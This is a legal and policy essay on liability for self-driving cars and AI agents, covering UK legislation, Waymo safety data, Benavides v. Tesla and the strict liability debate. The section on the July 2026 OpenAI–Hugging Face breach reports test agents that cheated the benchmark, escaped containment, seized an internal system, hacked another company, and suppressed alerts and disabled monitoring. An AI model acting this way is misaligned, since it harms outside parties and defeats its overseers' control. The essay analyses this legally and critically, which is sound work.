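If an insured car causes an accident while driving itself, the 2018 Act makes its insurer liable to anyone injured, including the car's user. The injured person has to prove that the car caused the accident, but not that anybody was careless or that the software was defective. Hogan Lovells' *The road ahead* explains that traditional motor insurance covers the driver's fault, whereas an accident in a self-driving car is more likely to come from a fault in the vehicle. Without the Act, the victim might have to sue the manufacturer.

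If a self-driving car hits a pedestrian and causes £500,000 of harm, but she was 20 per cent to blame for stepping out without looking, the insurer pays her £400,000. It can then recover that money from anyone else who was liable to her, such as the manufacturer. HSF Kramer's *Green light for new Automated and Electric Vehicles Act* (2018) points out that this right depends on the existing law of negligence and product liability. If the insurer cannot prove carelessness or a defect, it bears the loss and passes it on to its customers through premiums.

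The technical dispute therefore still takes place, but between two companies that can afford experts. The insurer may also have seen similar crashes, which helps it recognise a defect. Because a car is plainly a product, the insurer avoids most of the doubt about whether British product liability law covers software.

An owner who ignores a safety-critical software update may lose insurance cover for their own injuries. The insurer must still pay an injured pedestrian, and can then seek the money from the owner if the policy allows it.

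The insurer will need the car's data to bring a claim against the manufacturer. The 2024 Act allows ministers to require companies to share data with insurers, but Slaughter and May's *Shaping the future of automated vehicles* reports that the government is still considering how insurance and vehicle data storage should work.

### How much is in force

Most of the 2024 Act is not yet in force. In June 2026 the self-driving test, the company's duties and the user's immunity still had no start date. Two provisions took effect in January, extending existing offences to tampering with a car's software and fitting unsuitable software. Permits for automated taxi and bus services followed on 15 May, according to Simmons & Simmons' *Key Updates to the UK's Self-Driving Regime* (2026). According to parliamentary correspondence summarised by Beyond the Vote (2026), the full framework is due in late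 2027.

The insurer's duty to pay has been law since April 2021, but it applies only to cars that the government has listed as able to drive themselves safely. In June 2026 the Department for Transport wrote that Great Britain had no self-driving vehicles deployed at scale, so the duty has had little practical effect.

### 275 million miles

The draft principles set no numerical target, such as a percentage reduction in collisions. The department's main reason is that British trials will be too small to show whether a car has met one. *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report by Kalra and Paddock for the American research organisation RAND, calculated how large trials would need to be to show this.

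American drivers were then involved in about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. By the rule of three, a company that wants 95 per cent confidence that its cars are no worse must drive, without a single death,

3 ÷ (1.09 / 100,000,000) ≈ 275 million miles

*The Problem with Test Driving Autonomous Vehicles* reports the same figure from RAND. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take more than 12 years to cover that distance. If one person died during the test, the requirement would rise to about 435 million miles. British roads have roughly half as many deaths per mile as American roads, so a British trial would need around 600 million miles without a death.

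The calculation also assumes that neither the car nor its use changes, as the reliability researcher Lorenzo Strigini notes in a discussion quoted in Jones's *Autonomous Vehicle Safety* (2025). Few companies would leave their software unchanged for 12 years. Kalra and Paddock concluded that test-driving alone cannot establish safety, which is a good reason for the British scheme to combine behavioural tests with monitoring after approval.

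### What the crash records show

Ten years after RAND's report, one company, Waymo, has driven far enough for a useful comparison with human drivers. It runs driverless taxis in several American cities and publishes its own crash figures. *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, an American research body funded by insurers, analyses official crash reports. The Department for Transport quotes the results of a study of insurance claims by Waymo and the reinsurer Swiss Re.

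| Study | Driverless miles | Human baseline | Result for Waymo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo | 220.6 million, to March 2026 | Police-reported crashes in the same areas, adjusted for where its cars drive | 82% fewer injury crashes; 94% fewer with serious injury or death |
| IIHS | About 50 million, 2021–2024 | Drivers in the same places over the same period | 68% fewer crashes serious enough to report to police; 81% fewer injury crashes |
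| Swiss Re and Waymo | 25.3 million | Insurance claims against human drivers | 88% fewer property damage claims; 92% fewer injury claims |

These differences are too large to be due to chance. Waymo's cars had about three crashes with a serious injury or death, compared with about 50 expected from its baseline. The top of the 95 per cent interval, about nine crashes, would still be a reduction of more than 80 per cent. In the Swiss Re study, Waymo faced two injury claims, where human drivers would have faced about 26. With only two claims, the true reduction could be anywhere from about 72 to 99 per cent.

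None of the studies establishes a separate death rate. Waymo counts deaths together with serious injuries, and at the rate RAND used, human drivers would have been involved in only two or three deaths over 220.6 million miles. Any count of deaths also depends on whether it includes crashes that other drivers caused. In January 2025, a speeding driver in San Francisco hit a line of stopped vehicles, including an empty Waymo, and killed someone. Waymo's figures include crashes regardless of fault.

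The human baseline is the weakest part of these comparisons. About a third of injury crashes go unreported to the police, so Waymo adds an estimate of these to its human injury figures. The estimate is national and may not fit each city. Waymo also adjusts for where its cars drive but not for the time of day, although crashes are more common late at night. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks*, a peer-reviewed study of the first 56.7 million miles, used a similar method, but Kusano, Scanlon and the colleagues who wrote it with them work for Waymo.

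The IIHS researchers are independent of Waymo, but they had to judge which reported incidents an ordinary driver would have told the police about. They found 76 per cent fewer crashes in Phoenix, 35 per cent fewer in San Francisco and 4 per cent more in Austin, where the sample was small. They could not calculate a crash rate for any other company because only Waymo publishes its driverless mileage.

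### Whether being safer overall should limit liability

Over those 220.6 million miles, Waymo's cars had about 156 injury crashes, compared with the 863 its baseline predicts for human drivers. One could argue that a court should consider the 707 avoided crashes when someone injured in one of the 156 sues. A jury would not see the people who escaped injury, a concern Justice Scalia raised about medical devices in *Riegel*. If large verdicts led the company to run fewer cars, human drivers would cover more of those miles and injure more people. Every pedestrian in the city, including the claimant, was also safer because the cars were there.

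But a good total can include failures that the company could easily have prevented. Suppose 20 of the 156 crashes happened because the software lost track of cyclists who passed behind parked vans, and the company knew of the fault and could have fixed it cheaply. The company's record is still far better than that of human drivers, but 20 cyclists were hurt because it didn't fix the fault. A person who has driven safely for 30 years still has to pay when she runs a single red light, and the case for treating a company differently is weak.

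The average driver is also the wrong comparison for negligence, which requires reasonable care.

An overall record is more relevant when the same design choice causes some crashes and prevents others. Cautious braking, for example, might protect pedestrians but lead to more rear-end collisions. Waymo reports 93 per cent fewer crashes that injure pedestrians, but only 48 per cent fewer rear-end crashes that cause injury. If a driver who hit a braking Waymo claimed that its design was defective, a court should count the pedestrians the braking protects, but not crashes avoided for unrelated reasons, such as the absence of drunk driving.

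The 2018 Act offers a better way to reward a company for a safe fleet than giving it a defence against claims by the people its cars injure. The insurer pays every victim whatever the fleet's record, but a fleet with fewer crashes costs less to insure.

### Benavides v. Tesla

Waymo's results do not apply to driver assistance, which requires a person to keep watching the road. Waymo's cars are at Level 4 on a standard scale of automation, meaning that under certain conditions they need no human supervision. Most assistance systems on sale to the public are at Level 2. IIHS warns that supervising them is monotonous and that many drivers trust them too much.

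On 25 April 2019 George McGee was using Autopilot, Tesla's Level 2 system, in a Model S in Key Largo, Florida, when he dropped his phone and bent down to find it. The car ran a stop sign and a flashing red light at about 62 miles per hour, according to the news site Electrek, and hit a parked Chevrolet Tahoe. The crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon, who was 22, and severely injured her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

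In August 2025 a federal jury in Miami found McGee 67 per cent responsible and Tesla 33 per cent. Tesla's share of the roughly $129 million in compensation was about $43 million. The jury added $200 million in punitive damages against Tesla alone.

Both sides relied on the car's data. Autopilot had detected the stop sign, the parked car and one of the pedestrians, according to Quimbee's *Benavides v. Tesla, Inc*, so the claimants could argue that the car should have warned McGee or braked. Tesla answered that he had his foot on the accelerator, which overrode the system's control of the car's speed. Tesla had said it could not find the crash record that the car sent to its servers, but the claimants' expert recovered a copy from the car's own computer. Tesla called its failure to find the record a mistake. In October 2025 Judge Beth Bloom sanctioned the company for conduct in the case that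 she called "willful" and "deliberate".

Tesla also pointed out that it warned drivers to stay attentive and keep their hands on the wheel. The claimants replied that Tesla had exaggerated what Autopilot could do and let people use it on roads it was not designed for. McGee testified that he had trusted the car to brake for obstacles. The jury evidently accepted that he was mainly to blame, but did not think the warnings relieved Tesla of all responsibility.

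Under the British Acts, a system like Autopilot would not count as self-driving, because a person has to monitor it. McGee would have had no immunity, and the victims would have claimed against him and his ordinary motor insurer. From 7 January 2027, companies may not market such a system to British drivers as "self-driving" or "autonomous". "Autopilot" is not on the list of restricted words, but a wider offence in the 2024 Act covers marketing likely to mislead people into thinking a car can drive itself.

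#### The appeal

Judge Bloom upheld the verdict on 20 February 2026, and Tesla appealed to the Eleventh Circuit. The Washington Legal Foundation, which supports Tesla, argues in *WLF Asks Eleventh Circuit to Reverse Punitive Damages Award Against Tesla* (2026) that punitive damages have no basis when the driver was mainly responsible. Business groups object to any duty to adopt "non-standard automotive features", according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Benavides v. Tesla, Inc* (2026). This objection resembles the excuse the court rejected in *The T.J. Hooper*, where most tug owners did not supply radios.

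The attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia want the court to overturn the verdict or at least limit the punitive damages to three times the compensatory damages, as reported in 凤凰网's *Model S自动驾驶致路人死亡 特斯拉被判赔2.4亿美元！三州总检察长要求撤销判决* (2026). That limit would cut the punitive damages to about $128 million if it were based on Tesla's $43 million share of the compensatory damages, but would not reduce them if it were based on the full $129 million.

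The states also argue that very large awards discourage innovation that benefits society. This applies the argument about overall safety to the size of the award, and it is stronger there than as an argument against compensation. But it requires evidence that Autopilot made driving safer, and Waymo's figures cannot show that. The appeal was still pending in August 2026.

### What other uses of AI could borrow

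Much of the approval scheme would suit other AI systems. A regulator could authorise the stroke system for particular scanners and staffing levels, and make one company responsible for keeping it safe after every update. Penalties for hiding test results and restrictions on misleading names would work without insurance or accident statistics. A rule on handovers could also help radiologists by making them responsible only for scans that the system passed to them with enough time to read. But that would be fair to patients only if the system reliably recognised which scans it could not read.

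The insurer's duty to pay first is harder to copy. British drivers already had to carry insurance, so Parliament could build on existing policies. NHS trusts have a comparable state-backed scheme for negligence claims, but a company that runs an AI agent may have no cover. A car crash is also usually obvious, whereas the stroke patient's main difficulty is proving that the AI changed what happened to her, and she would still have to prove that to an insurer.

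Comparing the safety of an automated system with that of humans requires a count of human failures and a common unit of use. For driving, police reports provide the count and miles driven provide the unit. Hospitals could compare missed strokes per 1,000 patients if they checked readings against final diagnoses. General-purpose agents are harder to compare because nobody records how often human assistants delete the wrong file, and tasks are a poor unit when one may be a thousand times riskier than another.

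## The OpenAI and Hugging Face breach, a harm caused during testing

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing to find out how dangerous such models are escaped from their isolated environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company whose platform developers use to share AI models and datasets. The model behind most of the intrusion was a research prototype that OpenAI never intended to release. The breach contradicts an assumption behind approval schemes like the British one for self-driving cars, which is that a system endangers the public only once people start using it.

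### What happened

The test, called ExploitGym, measures how well a model can find and exploit security flaws. OpenAI switched off some of the models' safeguards for it, because testers learn little about the abilities of a model that refuses to attack anything. In its first public account, OpenAI (2026) said that the agents had looked for a way to cheat and inferred that Hugging Face might hold the answers. Most of these dates come from a longer technical report that OpenAI published on 26 August.

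| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| About 26 May | An OpenAI team notices agents using the internet without permission |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool raises an alert, and staff on call advise that the test need not stop |
| 5 July | After another alert, staff find that agents have taken control of an internal system; they take it offline and add protections |
| 7 July | OpenAI resumes its cybersecurity tests |
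| 8 July | Agents reach the internet again |
| 10–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face and copy four private code repositories |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces the intrusion without knowing who was responsible |
| 19–20 July | A new alert leads OpenAI to connect its agents with the intrusion; it tells Hugging Face and stops the test |
| 21 July | OpenAI announces its role |
| 25 July | OpenAI stops all training and use of the prototype |

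About 700 agents took part, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reported no evidence of tampering with the public models and datasets on its platform. Hugging Face later found that the agents had accessed five customer datasets. OpenAI's statement that the incident did not affect customer data refers to the data of OpenAI's own customers.

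California says OpenAI claims to have learned of the attack from Hugging Face, but OpenAI's report says its own alert led it to contact Hugging Face. In both accounts, OpenAI did not know what its agents had done until a week after the intrusion ended.

### When the test is the hazard

The 1986 Chernobyl explosion also happened during a safety test, for which the operators had disabled some of the reactor's protection systems. A test that removes safeguards needs its own safety argument, because the argument for the finished product usually depends on those safeguards.

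With the models' safeguards off, OpenAI relied on containment and on staff to notice if containment failed. OpenAI concluded in its report that the guardrails it uses for released products would have flagged the agents' activity as unsafe. Some of those guardrails would have spoiled the measurement by blocking attacks, but a monitor that only alerted staff would not have. OpenAI therefore supervised the prototype less closely than the weaker models its customers were using.

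Many legal rules also apply only once a model is released. The EU AI Act mostly exempts research and testing before a model reaches the market or enters service. California's SB 53 covers models that a company uses only internally, but it requires a report on loss of control only if somebody dies or is physically injured, and the breach caused no deaths or physical injuries. A developer must also report a model that deceives the developer to get around its controls, if this shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe, but OpenAI could dispute whether the breach met these conditions.

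The harm to Hugging Face did not come from a failure in anything it had bought from OpenAI. OpenAI was a customer of Hugging Face, and first contacted it on 17 July to ask whether the intruder had taken OpenAI's data. Responsibility is easier to divide here than in the hospital case because OpenAI built the agents, ran them and chose the test conditions.

### Investigations and lawsuits

Hugging Face reported the intrusion to law enforcement before it knew whose agents were involved. Its chief executive, Clement Delangue, later said the company strongly believed OpenAI had "no malicious intent", according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*.

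In August, a coalition of 15 states demanded answers from OpenAI and told it to preserve its records. The Pennsylvania Attorney General's Office wrote in *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI* that OpenAI had "released" an experimental model. That word is misleading because the harm occurred during testing, and the difference between testing and release matters for product liability.

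A US Senate subcommittee and the attorneys general of several states opened inquiries. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, confirmed a wider investigation of OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies. On 28 September, Florida, which was already suing OpenAI, asked a court to stop the company from developing models without independent oversight.

The next day a nonprofit, Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST), sued OpenAI in San Francisco. Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026) quotes LASST's founder, Tyler Whitmer, as saying that LASST sued because Hugging Face, the obvious claimant, had not. LASST is seeking court orders rather than damages. OpenAI calls the suit "completely without merit".

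California sued OpenAI on 16 November. The Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI knowingly developed dangerous models without adequate safeguards and misled the public about its precautions. It also alleges that OpenAI has admitted losing control of agents more than 80 times during testing. According to Xinhua, the state says OpenAI had publicly disclosed only 27 of these incidents.

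According to *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026), OpenAI replied that the state appeared to be singling it out over a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified. The company also pointed to the reports it has published and the safeguards it has strengthened. There is evidence that the problem is widespread, since the complaint by Irreplaceable Education Fund cites press reports that several companies were investigating thousands of similar events. But under *The T.J. Hooper*, a whole industry can be careless, so OpenAI's reply would be a weak defence to negligence.

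### Which claims fit the facts

#### Computer access and intent

A claim under laws against hacking would usually have to show a guilty state of mind. The main US federal statute covers people who access a computer "intentionally" without authorisation, and California's covers those who do so "knowingly". Britain's Computer Misuse Act 1990 requires the offender to know that the access is unauthorised. These laws don't require malice, so Delangue's remark does not settle the matter. For example, a student who breaks into a company's server out of curiosity still does so knowingly.

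Nobody at OpenAI told the agents to enter Hugging Face. LASST relies on a California law, in force since January 2026, that stops a defendant from arguing that an AI system "autonomously caused the harm". The law removes that defence, but the claimant still has to prove knowledge. It also refers to harm "to the plaintiff", which fits Hugging Face better than LASST, a nonprofit that sued on its own behalf.

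A court could supply the missing knowledge by attributing what the agents knew to the company, as courts do with what employees learn at work. LASST's complaint cites an independent report by METR in which some agents described their conduct as "out of scope and unethical" in their written reasoning. But an AI system is not an employee or a legal person, and its written reasoning may not reliably show why it acted.

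LASST could instead rely on what OpenAI's staff knew. Carelessly failing to contain an agent is different from knowingly breaking into another company, though a court might be less forgiving if staff had seen their agents break into other companies before and had run them again. By 7 July, OpenAI's staff knew that agents had reached the internet and taken over an internal system. That is strong evidence of carelessness, but it does not show that they knew the agents would break into another company.

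In May, during separate work, agents had used leaked login tokens belonging to Hugging Face users. If discovery showed that the people who restarted the tests already knew that, LASST would have a much better claim.

Even if LASST wins, the same difficulty could arise again. The order it proposes would forbid OpenAI from "knowingly" accessing other people's computers through its agents. If agents did so again without anyone's knowledge, OpenAI could argue that it had not broken the order.

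#### Negligence

Hugging Face could claim negligence without showing that anyone at OpenAI intended or knew of the intrusion. Breach of duty looks like the easiest part to prove. Suppose, using invented figures, that the break-in did $20 million of harm and that another week of checks before restarting the tests would have cost $1 million. By Hand's formula, the delay was worth its cost if it would have reduced the chance of a break-in by more than five percentage points. Agents had already got around OpenAI's controls at least twice in six weeks, so a reduction that large seems likely. OpenAI could answer that its repairs looked adequate at the time and that the agents then found a different, unknown flaw.

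Hugging Face had to investigate, replace credentials and repair its systems. The main obstacle to recovering those costs is that courts are reluctant to award damages for purely financial harm. In 2019 California's Supreme Court rejected claims by businesses that lost income because of a large gas leak near Los Angeles. Hugging Face has a better argument than those businesses because the agents entered its own servers and changed things there, but a court would have to decide whether that counts as damage to property.

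#### Product liability

American product liability generally applies to companies that sell or otherwise distribute a product, and OpenAI did neither with the prototype. OpenAI did sell GPT-5.6 Sol, which also took part in the intrusion, but the agents ran a version with reduced safeguards that no customer could buy. The EU's new directive would not help Hugging Face either, because it compensates only individuals and gives a defence to manufacturers that have not put the product on the market or into service.

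Strict liability for dangerous activities would fit better than liability for defective products, because it could apply to the test itself. In October, Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy proposed a separate rule that would make companies liable when their agents hack into other people's systems.

#### Unfair practices and public nuisance

California's Unfair Competition Law prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, and it lets the attorney general sue without showing that the state lost anything. Part of the state's case concerns OpenAI's statements about itself. If the company told the public that it tested models under strict control while its staff knew that agents were escaping, the state can argue that OpenAI misled people. That argument doesn't require proof that anyone meant to hack Hugging Face.

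Private claimants under the same law must have lost money or property. LASST says its staff diverted dozens of hours from other projects to brief regulators and the public. Those hours may count as a loss, although time spent preparing a lawsuit does not. In 2023, California's Supreme Court accepted staff time as a loss when a doctors' association had spent it responding to an insurer's policy.

The penalty is up to $2,500 per violation for each of the two OpenAI defendants. If a court counted 80 losses of control as 80 violations by each, the total would be

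80 × 2 × $2,500 = $400,000

which would hardly matter to OpenAI. But California courts have sometimes counted the people who received a misleading statement. One million readers would raise the maximum to $5 billion, though judges have wide discretion to set a lower figure. The state also wants OpenAI to give up any profits from the alleged violations and to change how it develops models.

The state's second claim is that OpenAI's testing is a public nuisance, meaning an interference with rights the community shares. The hacking of one company's servers would be a weak basis for that claim, so the state argues that future losses of control could endanger any service connected to the internet. The other incidents therefore matter as much to its case as the attack on Hugging Face.

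### The argument over "rogue" agents

Headlines soon described the agents as having gone rogue, including Fatimah's (2026) *OpenAI says its AI model went rogue and hacked startup*. In *Don't Let 'Misaligned' and 'Rogue' Agents Obscure Corporate Accountability*, Nguyen, Meyer and colleagues (2026) object that such language hides management decisions. They argue that a model's outputs result from human choices and show no intent or knowledge of its own. They count 64 days from the first warning in May to the shutdown of the last copy of the prototype on 29 July, and stress that OpenAI chose to restart its tests after finding that agents had taken over an internal system. They warn that an investigator who starts by asking why the model misbehaved may end up building the company's defence.

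California takes a similar view, calling the attack "entirely foreseeable". But the word "rogue" does not always help OpenAI. Law360's *OpenAI Knew AI Was Rogue Before Hugging Face, Suit Says* describes LASST's case as an allegation that OpenAI knew its agents were running amok. On that account, OpenAI should have stopped the agents because they were out of control.

The argument of Nguyen and colleagues also has a disadvantage for claimants. If agents have no knowledge, claimants cannot use the agents' written reasoning to prove the knowledge that the hacking laws require, and LASST has to show that the staff had it.

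The opposing view is that some of the behaviour was new. OpenAI says the agents' actions were unintended, that they began communicating with each other unexpectedly, and that this was the first known case of a group of AI agents attacking without authorisation. A careful company might have been surprised too, in which case, even with new managers, researchers would still need to learn why the agents behaved as they did. But part of the explanation is OpenAI's own training, which taught the prototype to be persistent and to work with other agents.

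How foreseeable the harm was depends on the date. In early May, OpenAI could plausibly say that it did not expect agents to cooperate in getting around its controls. After 5 July it no longer could, even if nobody had predicted that Hugging Face would be the target. Nguyen and colleagues overstate their case when they write that there is no evidence the agents were uncontrollable. OpenAI could switch them off, but it had failed to contain them, and its early July repairs lasted about a day after the tests resumed.

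It was clear whom to sue over the breach. *The OpenAI hacking case shows corporate liability can work* (Lopez, 2026) contrasts these agents with a hypothetical one that pays for its own server and has no identifiable owner.

### Changes to safety assurance

OpenAI withdrew ExploitGym, locked away the prototype and initially cut its research environment off from outside networks. Its plan covers containment, monitoring, training and incident response. It now wants several independent controls for each danger, so that one unknown flaw is not enough to let an agent out. It also plans to have AI systems attack its defences regularly, and promises to monitor models' reasoning during research. In November it added the safety reviews described earlier.

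Monitoring may be the weakest part of this plan. In early October, Boone reports, OpenAI disclosed that agents its staff were using had been able to suppress alerts and disable monitoring. Outsiders also have little evidence about whether the repairs work. METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety group, reviewed the agents' behaviour but did not assess the safeguards, OpenAI's investigation or its planned repairs.

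In June the monitoring tool worked but staff let the test continue, so better detection would not have been enough. OpenAI has promised to centralise incident response, which could help if it gives somebody outside the research team the power to stop a test. A safety case for the test could also set a stopping rule in advance. One such rule, which would have stopped testing in May, would require staff to end the test if any agent reached the internet and to restart only after an independent reviewer had checked the repair.

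## Strict liability and insurance for the most capable systems

In a negligence claim over the July breach, Hugging Face could name a precaution that OpenAI skipped, such as another week of checks before restarting its tests. Outsiders would find other precautions much harder to name. For example, a developer might make its agents safer by changing how it trains them, and no court would know that the change was possible. If no court can identify the precaution a developer left out, the developer pays nothing under negligence but would still pay for the harm under strict liability.

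### Precautions that a court cannot identify

Suppose a developer's agents will do $200 million of damage to outsiders each year, and the developer could take two precautions.

| Precaution | Cost per year | Damage prevented | Could a court tell that it was reasonable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A person approves every large deletion | $10 million | $60 million | Yes |
| A training method that only the developer's researchers understand | $20 million | $70 million | No |

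Under negligence, the developer takes the first precaution because leaving it out would be careless. It then owes nothing for the remaining $140 million of damage, so it has no financial reason to spend $20 million on the training method. Under strict liability, it takes both precautions and pays for the $70 million of damage that remains. The total cost of precautions and damage falls from $150 million to $100 million.

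The same reasoning applies to research. A project with a one-in-four chance of halving that last $70 million is worth almost $9 million a year to a developer that pays for the damage. Under negligence, the project could even be a burden, since courts may require a precaution once it is known. Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* (2026) also argues that liability gives companies a direct financial reason to look for risks before release.

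Strict liability also affects how widely a company deploys its system. If a product earns $5 million a year and does $8 million of damage despite every reasonable precaution, a strictly liable developer will withdraw it. Withdrawal is good for society only if the developer's profit reflects most of the product's value. If customers gain another $6 million beyond what they pay, withdrawing the product leaves society worse off. This is Ramakrishnan's main worry about strict liability for foundation models.

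In *Tort Liability When AI Goes Rogue*, Hawthorne asks whether negligence is adequate if reasonable care cannot eliminate the risk that agents will harm third parties. The answer depends on how much harm remains after reasonable care. That remaining harm may be modest and well understood for a stroke system with a long test record, but it could be most of the harm for agents that have repeatedly surprised their developers.

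### Gabriel Weil's proposal

Gabriel Weil, a law professor at the University of Houston, is the best-known advocate of strict liability for advanced AI. In *Liability Could Rein In Rogue AI Agents. Current Law Falls Short*, Weil (2026) argues for changes that would hold companies responsible for their systems' conduct and for catastrophic risks. He told Bloomberg that agents could do things that would be crimes if a human did them, "and yet no one could be liable under current law" (quoted in Stanciuc, 2026, *Trump’s AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear*).

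Gabriel Weil proposes a way to hold developers liable for risking disasters too large for anyone to pay for. His plan, discussed in AXRP's *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil* (2024), would let people sue over "nearly catastrophic" events. The court would award ordinary damages for the harm done and punitive damages for the much larger risk the developer took.

Suppose releasing a model carries a 20 per cent chance of an accident that does $50 million of damage, and a one-in-10,000 chance of a catastrophe that does $10 trillion. The expected loss from the catastrophe is $1 billion, but no company could pay for it afterwards. To make the developer face that $1 billion in advance, a court would have to add to the award for the smaller accident

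$1 billion ÷ 0.20 = $5 billion

The $50 million accident would then cost the developer $5.05 billion. Cognitive Revolution's *Liability for AI Harms* observes that under this scheme even small incidents could threaten a major AI company's survival.

The result depends almost entirely on a probability that nobody can measure. The addition falls to $50 million at one in a million and rises to $50 billion at one in 1,000. The developer's own safety case might be the best evidence of the probability, and Clymer and colleagues give one in 1,000 as an example threshold. A developer that recorded such a number would give claimants the basis for a ruinous award, so the proposal would strengthen the existing incentive to keep safety records vague.

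American law is another obstacle. A legislature could drop the usual requirement of malice, but punitive damages of 100 times the compensation would far exceed the ratio that the Supreme Court has suggested as a constitutional limit. The method also depends on a smaller accident with the same causes happening first, so nobody would have a claim in time if a model behaved well until it could do irreversible harm.

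### Objections to strict liability

Many of the worst imaginable harms involve a criminal using the model. The Institute for Law & AI told US senators that existing law will not deter malicious misuse enough. A terrorist can seldom pay damages, whereas a developer might have prevented the attack. But van der Merwe and colleagues note that courts have sometimes shielded gun manufacturers from liability for foreseeable shootings, partly because the courts thought such liability socially undesirable.

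If claimants still have to prove causation, strict liability would not make developers pay for every fraud in which a criminal used a chatbot to draft an email, because most fraudsters could have written the email themselves. Critics fear that it would, but their concern is more reasonable when a model gives a criminal real help that the developer had no practical way to refuse, such as an explanation of ordinary chemistry.

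Strict liability is harder on developers that release a model's weights for anyone to download, because they cannot monitor users or withdraw the model, and they earn little from later uses to pay for insurance. Kahn (2026), in *Strict liability is gaining traction as an idea for forcing AI companies*, lists the effect on open-source development among the idea's main drawbacks. One could argue that developers should consider all the harm a release might cause precisely because they cannot reverse it. But openness also benefits researchers and small companies that pay the developer nothing. A foreign developer with no American assets might also ignore an American judgment, so the rule could restrain domestic releases without stopping foreign ones.

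The objection that liability would slow innovation is partly about uncertainty. *The Case for AI Liability* (Weil, 2025) responds to Kevin Frazier, a legal scholar who wants a federal moratorium on state AI rules. Frazier argues that norms for AI are too new for ordinary tort law and that differing state rules would hurt smaller developers. His argument about norms is stronger against negligence than against strict liability, because under strict liability a jury need not decide what a reasonable developer would have done. Differences between states would remain a problem under either rule.

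Strict liability could also concentrate the market, because a large company can absorb an occasional $100 million claim that would bankrupt a small one. Kahn adds that developers might move into their customers' businesses, presumably because a company that has to pay for misuse of its model would rather control the application itself. But there is also an opposite effect, since a small company has less to lose and can take risks that a large competitor would avoid.

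### When the harm exceeds the firm's assets

The largest gap in the economic argument is that a company cannot pay more than it has. Suppose an AI system has a 1 per cent chance of causing $50 billion of harm. The expected harm is $500 million. If the developer can pay only $5 billion, its expected payment is

1% × $5 billion = $50 million

A precaution that costs $100 million and halves the probability would save society $250 million on average. It would save the developer only $25 million, so the developer would decline it, even under strict liability.

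A strictly liable developer would find the precaution worth taking only if it could pay at least $20 billion. Negligence would do better here, provided that a court could identify the precaution. A developer that took it would not be liable, so it would avoid the whole 1 per cent chance of paying, rather than half of it as under strict liability. The precaution would then be worthwhile for any developer able to pay at least $10 billion. A developer with $15 billion would take the precaution under negligence but not under strict liability.

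| What the developer can pay | Negligence | Strict liability |
|---|---|---|
| $5 billion | Declines | Declines |
| $15 billion | Takes the precaution | Declines |
| $25 billion | Takes the precaution | Takes the precaution |

The case for strict liability is strongest when outsiders can't easily judge a company's precautions and the company can pay for the harm it causes. Market value is only a rough guide to what a company can pay, because much of that value could disappear after a disaster. Companies can also reduce the money available for compensation by putting dangerous work in a subsidiary with few assets.

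Character.AI, whose app was at issue in *Garcia*, may become an example of a company unable to pay its claims. Kahn reported in October 2026 that it had filed for bankruptcy. In the United States, a bankruptcy filing normally pauses lawsuits against the company. People with unpaid injury claims are usually unsecured creditors, who rank behind lenders with security over the company's assets. If a hypothetical company had $60 million, owed secured lenders $40 million and faced $200 million in unsecured claims, an injured family would receive ten cents for each dollar it was owed, plus any insurance payment.

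The filing shows why the identity of the other defendants matters. The pause on lawsuits does not normally protect a solvent co-defendant, so the ruling that let Garcia sue Google as well could be worth more to later claimants than a clear victory against Character.AI alone. In 2024 Google paid a reported $2.7 billion to license Character.AI's technology and hire its founders, and much of that money went to shareholders. The filing does not establish that lawsuits caused Character.AI's difficulties or that families will go unpaid, since companies also use bankruptcy to reorganise.

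### The proposals compared

The Trump administration favours liability under existing law. Eastland (2026), in *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue*, reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and former White House adviser David Sacks think this would work better than new rules. Her legal sources doubt that existing law is strong enough, since few precedents establish who must pay for an AI agent's conduct or how careful developers have to be.

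Several people have proposed changing the law. The breach at Hugging Face is a useful test of how far each proposal would go.

| Proposal | Who would be liable, and for what | The Hugging Face breach |
|---|---|---|
| CLAIM Act draft | Developers, for harm their agents cause, even if they took reasonable care | Probably covered, if the final text includes testing |
| SAFE AI Act draft | Developers, for their models' unintended actions against third parties | Probably covered, on the same condition |
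| Hawley–Murphy bill | Developers and operators, for hacking by agents | Covered if OpenAI failed to limit the agents reasonably |
| Future of Life Institute model bill | Frontier developers, for catastrophic harm, whatever care they took | Not covered, because the harm was too small |
| Sam Altman's suggestion | Companies whose models can carry out cyberattacks on their own | Probably covered |
| Withdrawn EU directive | People and companies whose fault causes harm through an AI system | Covered only if OpenAI was at fault |

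#### American drafts

Representative Lori Trahan released her draft of the Clear Liability for Artificial Intelligence Misconduct (CLAIM) Act on 7 October 2026. The bill would make it easier for third parties, who have no contract with the developer, to sue (Wu, 2026, *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*). On the same day, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee published a separate framework on catastrophic risks, according to Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*.

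The draft SAFE AI Act would combine liability with government evaluators placed inside AI companies, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026). This combination helps address the limited-assets problem, because an evaluator can object to a dangerous test before it causes a loss that the developer could not pay for.

The bill from Senators Hawley and Murphy is closer to a negligence standard. Stanciuc says it would make developers liable if they do not put reasonable limits on their models' hacking skills. Graham (2026), in *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say*, adds that operators would be liable too, and that liability could be criminal as well as civil. A reasonableness standard is easier to defend for criminal punishment than for compensation, because it would be hard to justify imprisoning people who took proper care.

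#### A model bill for catastrophes

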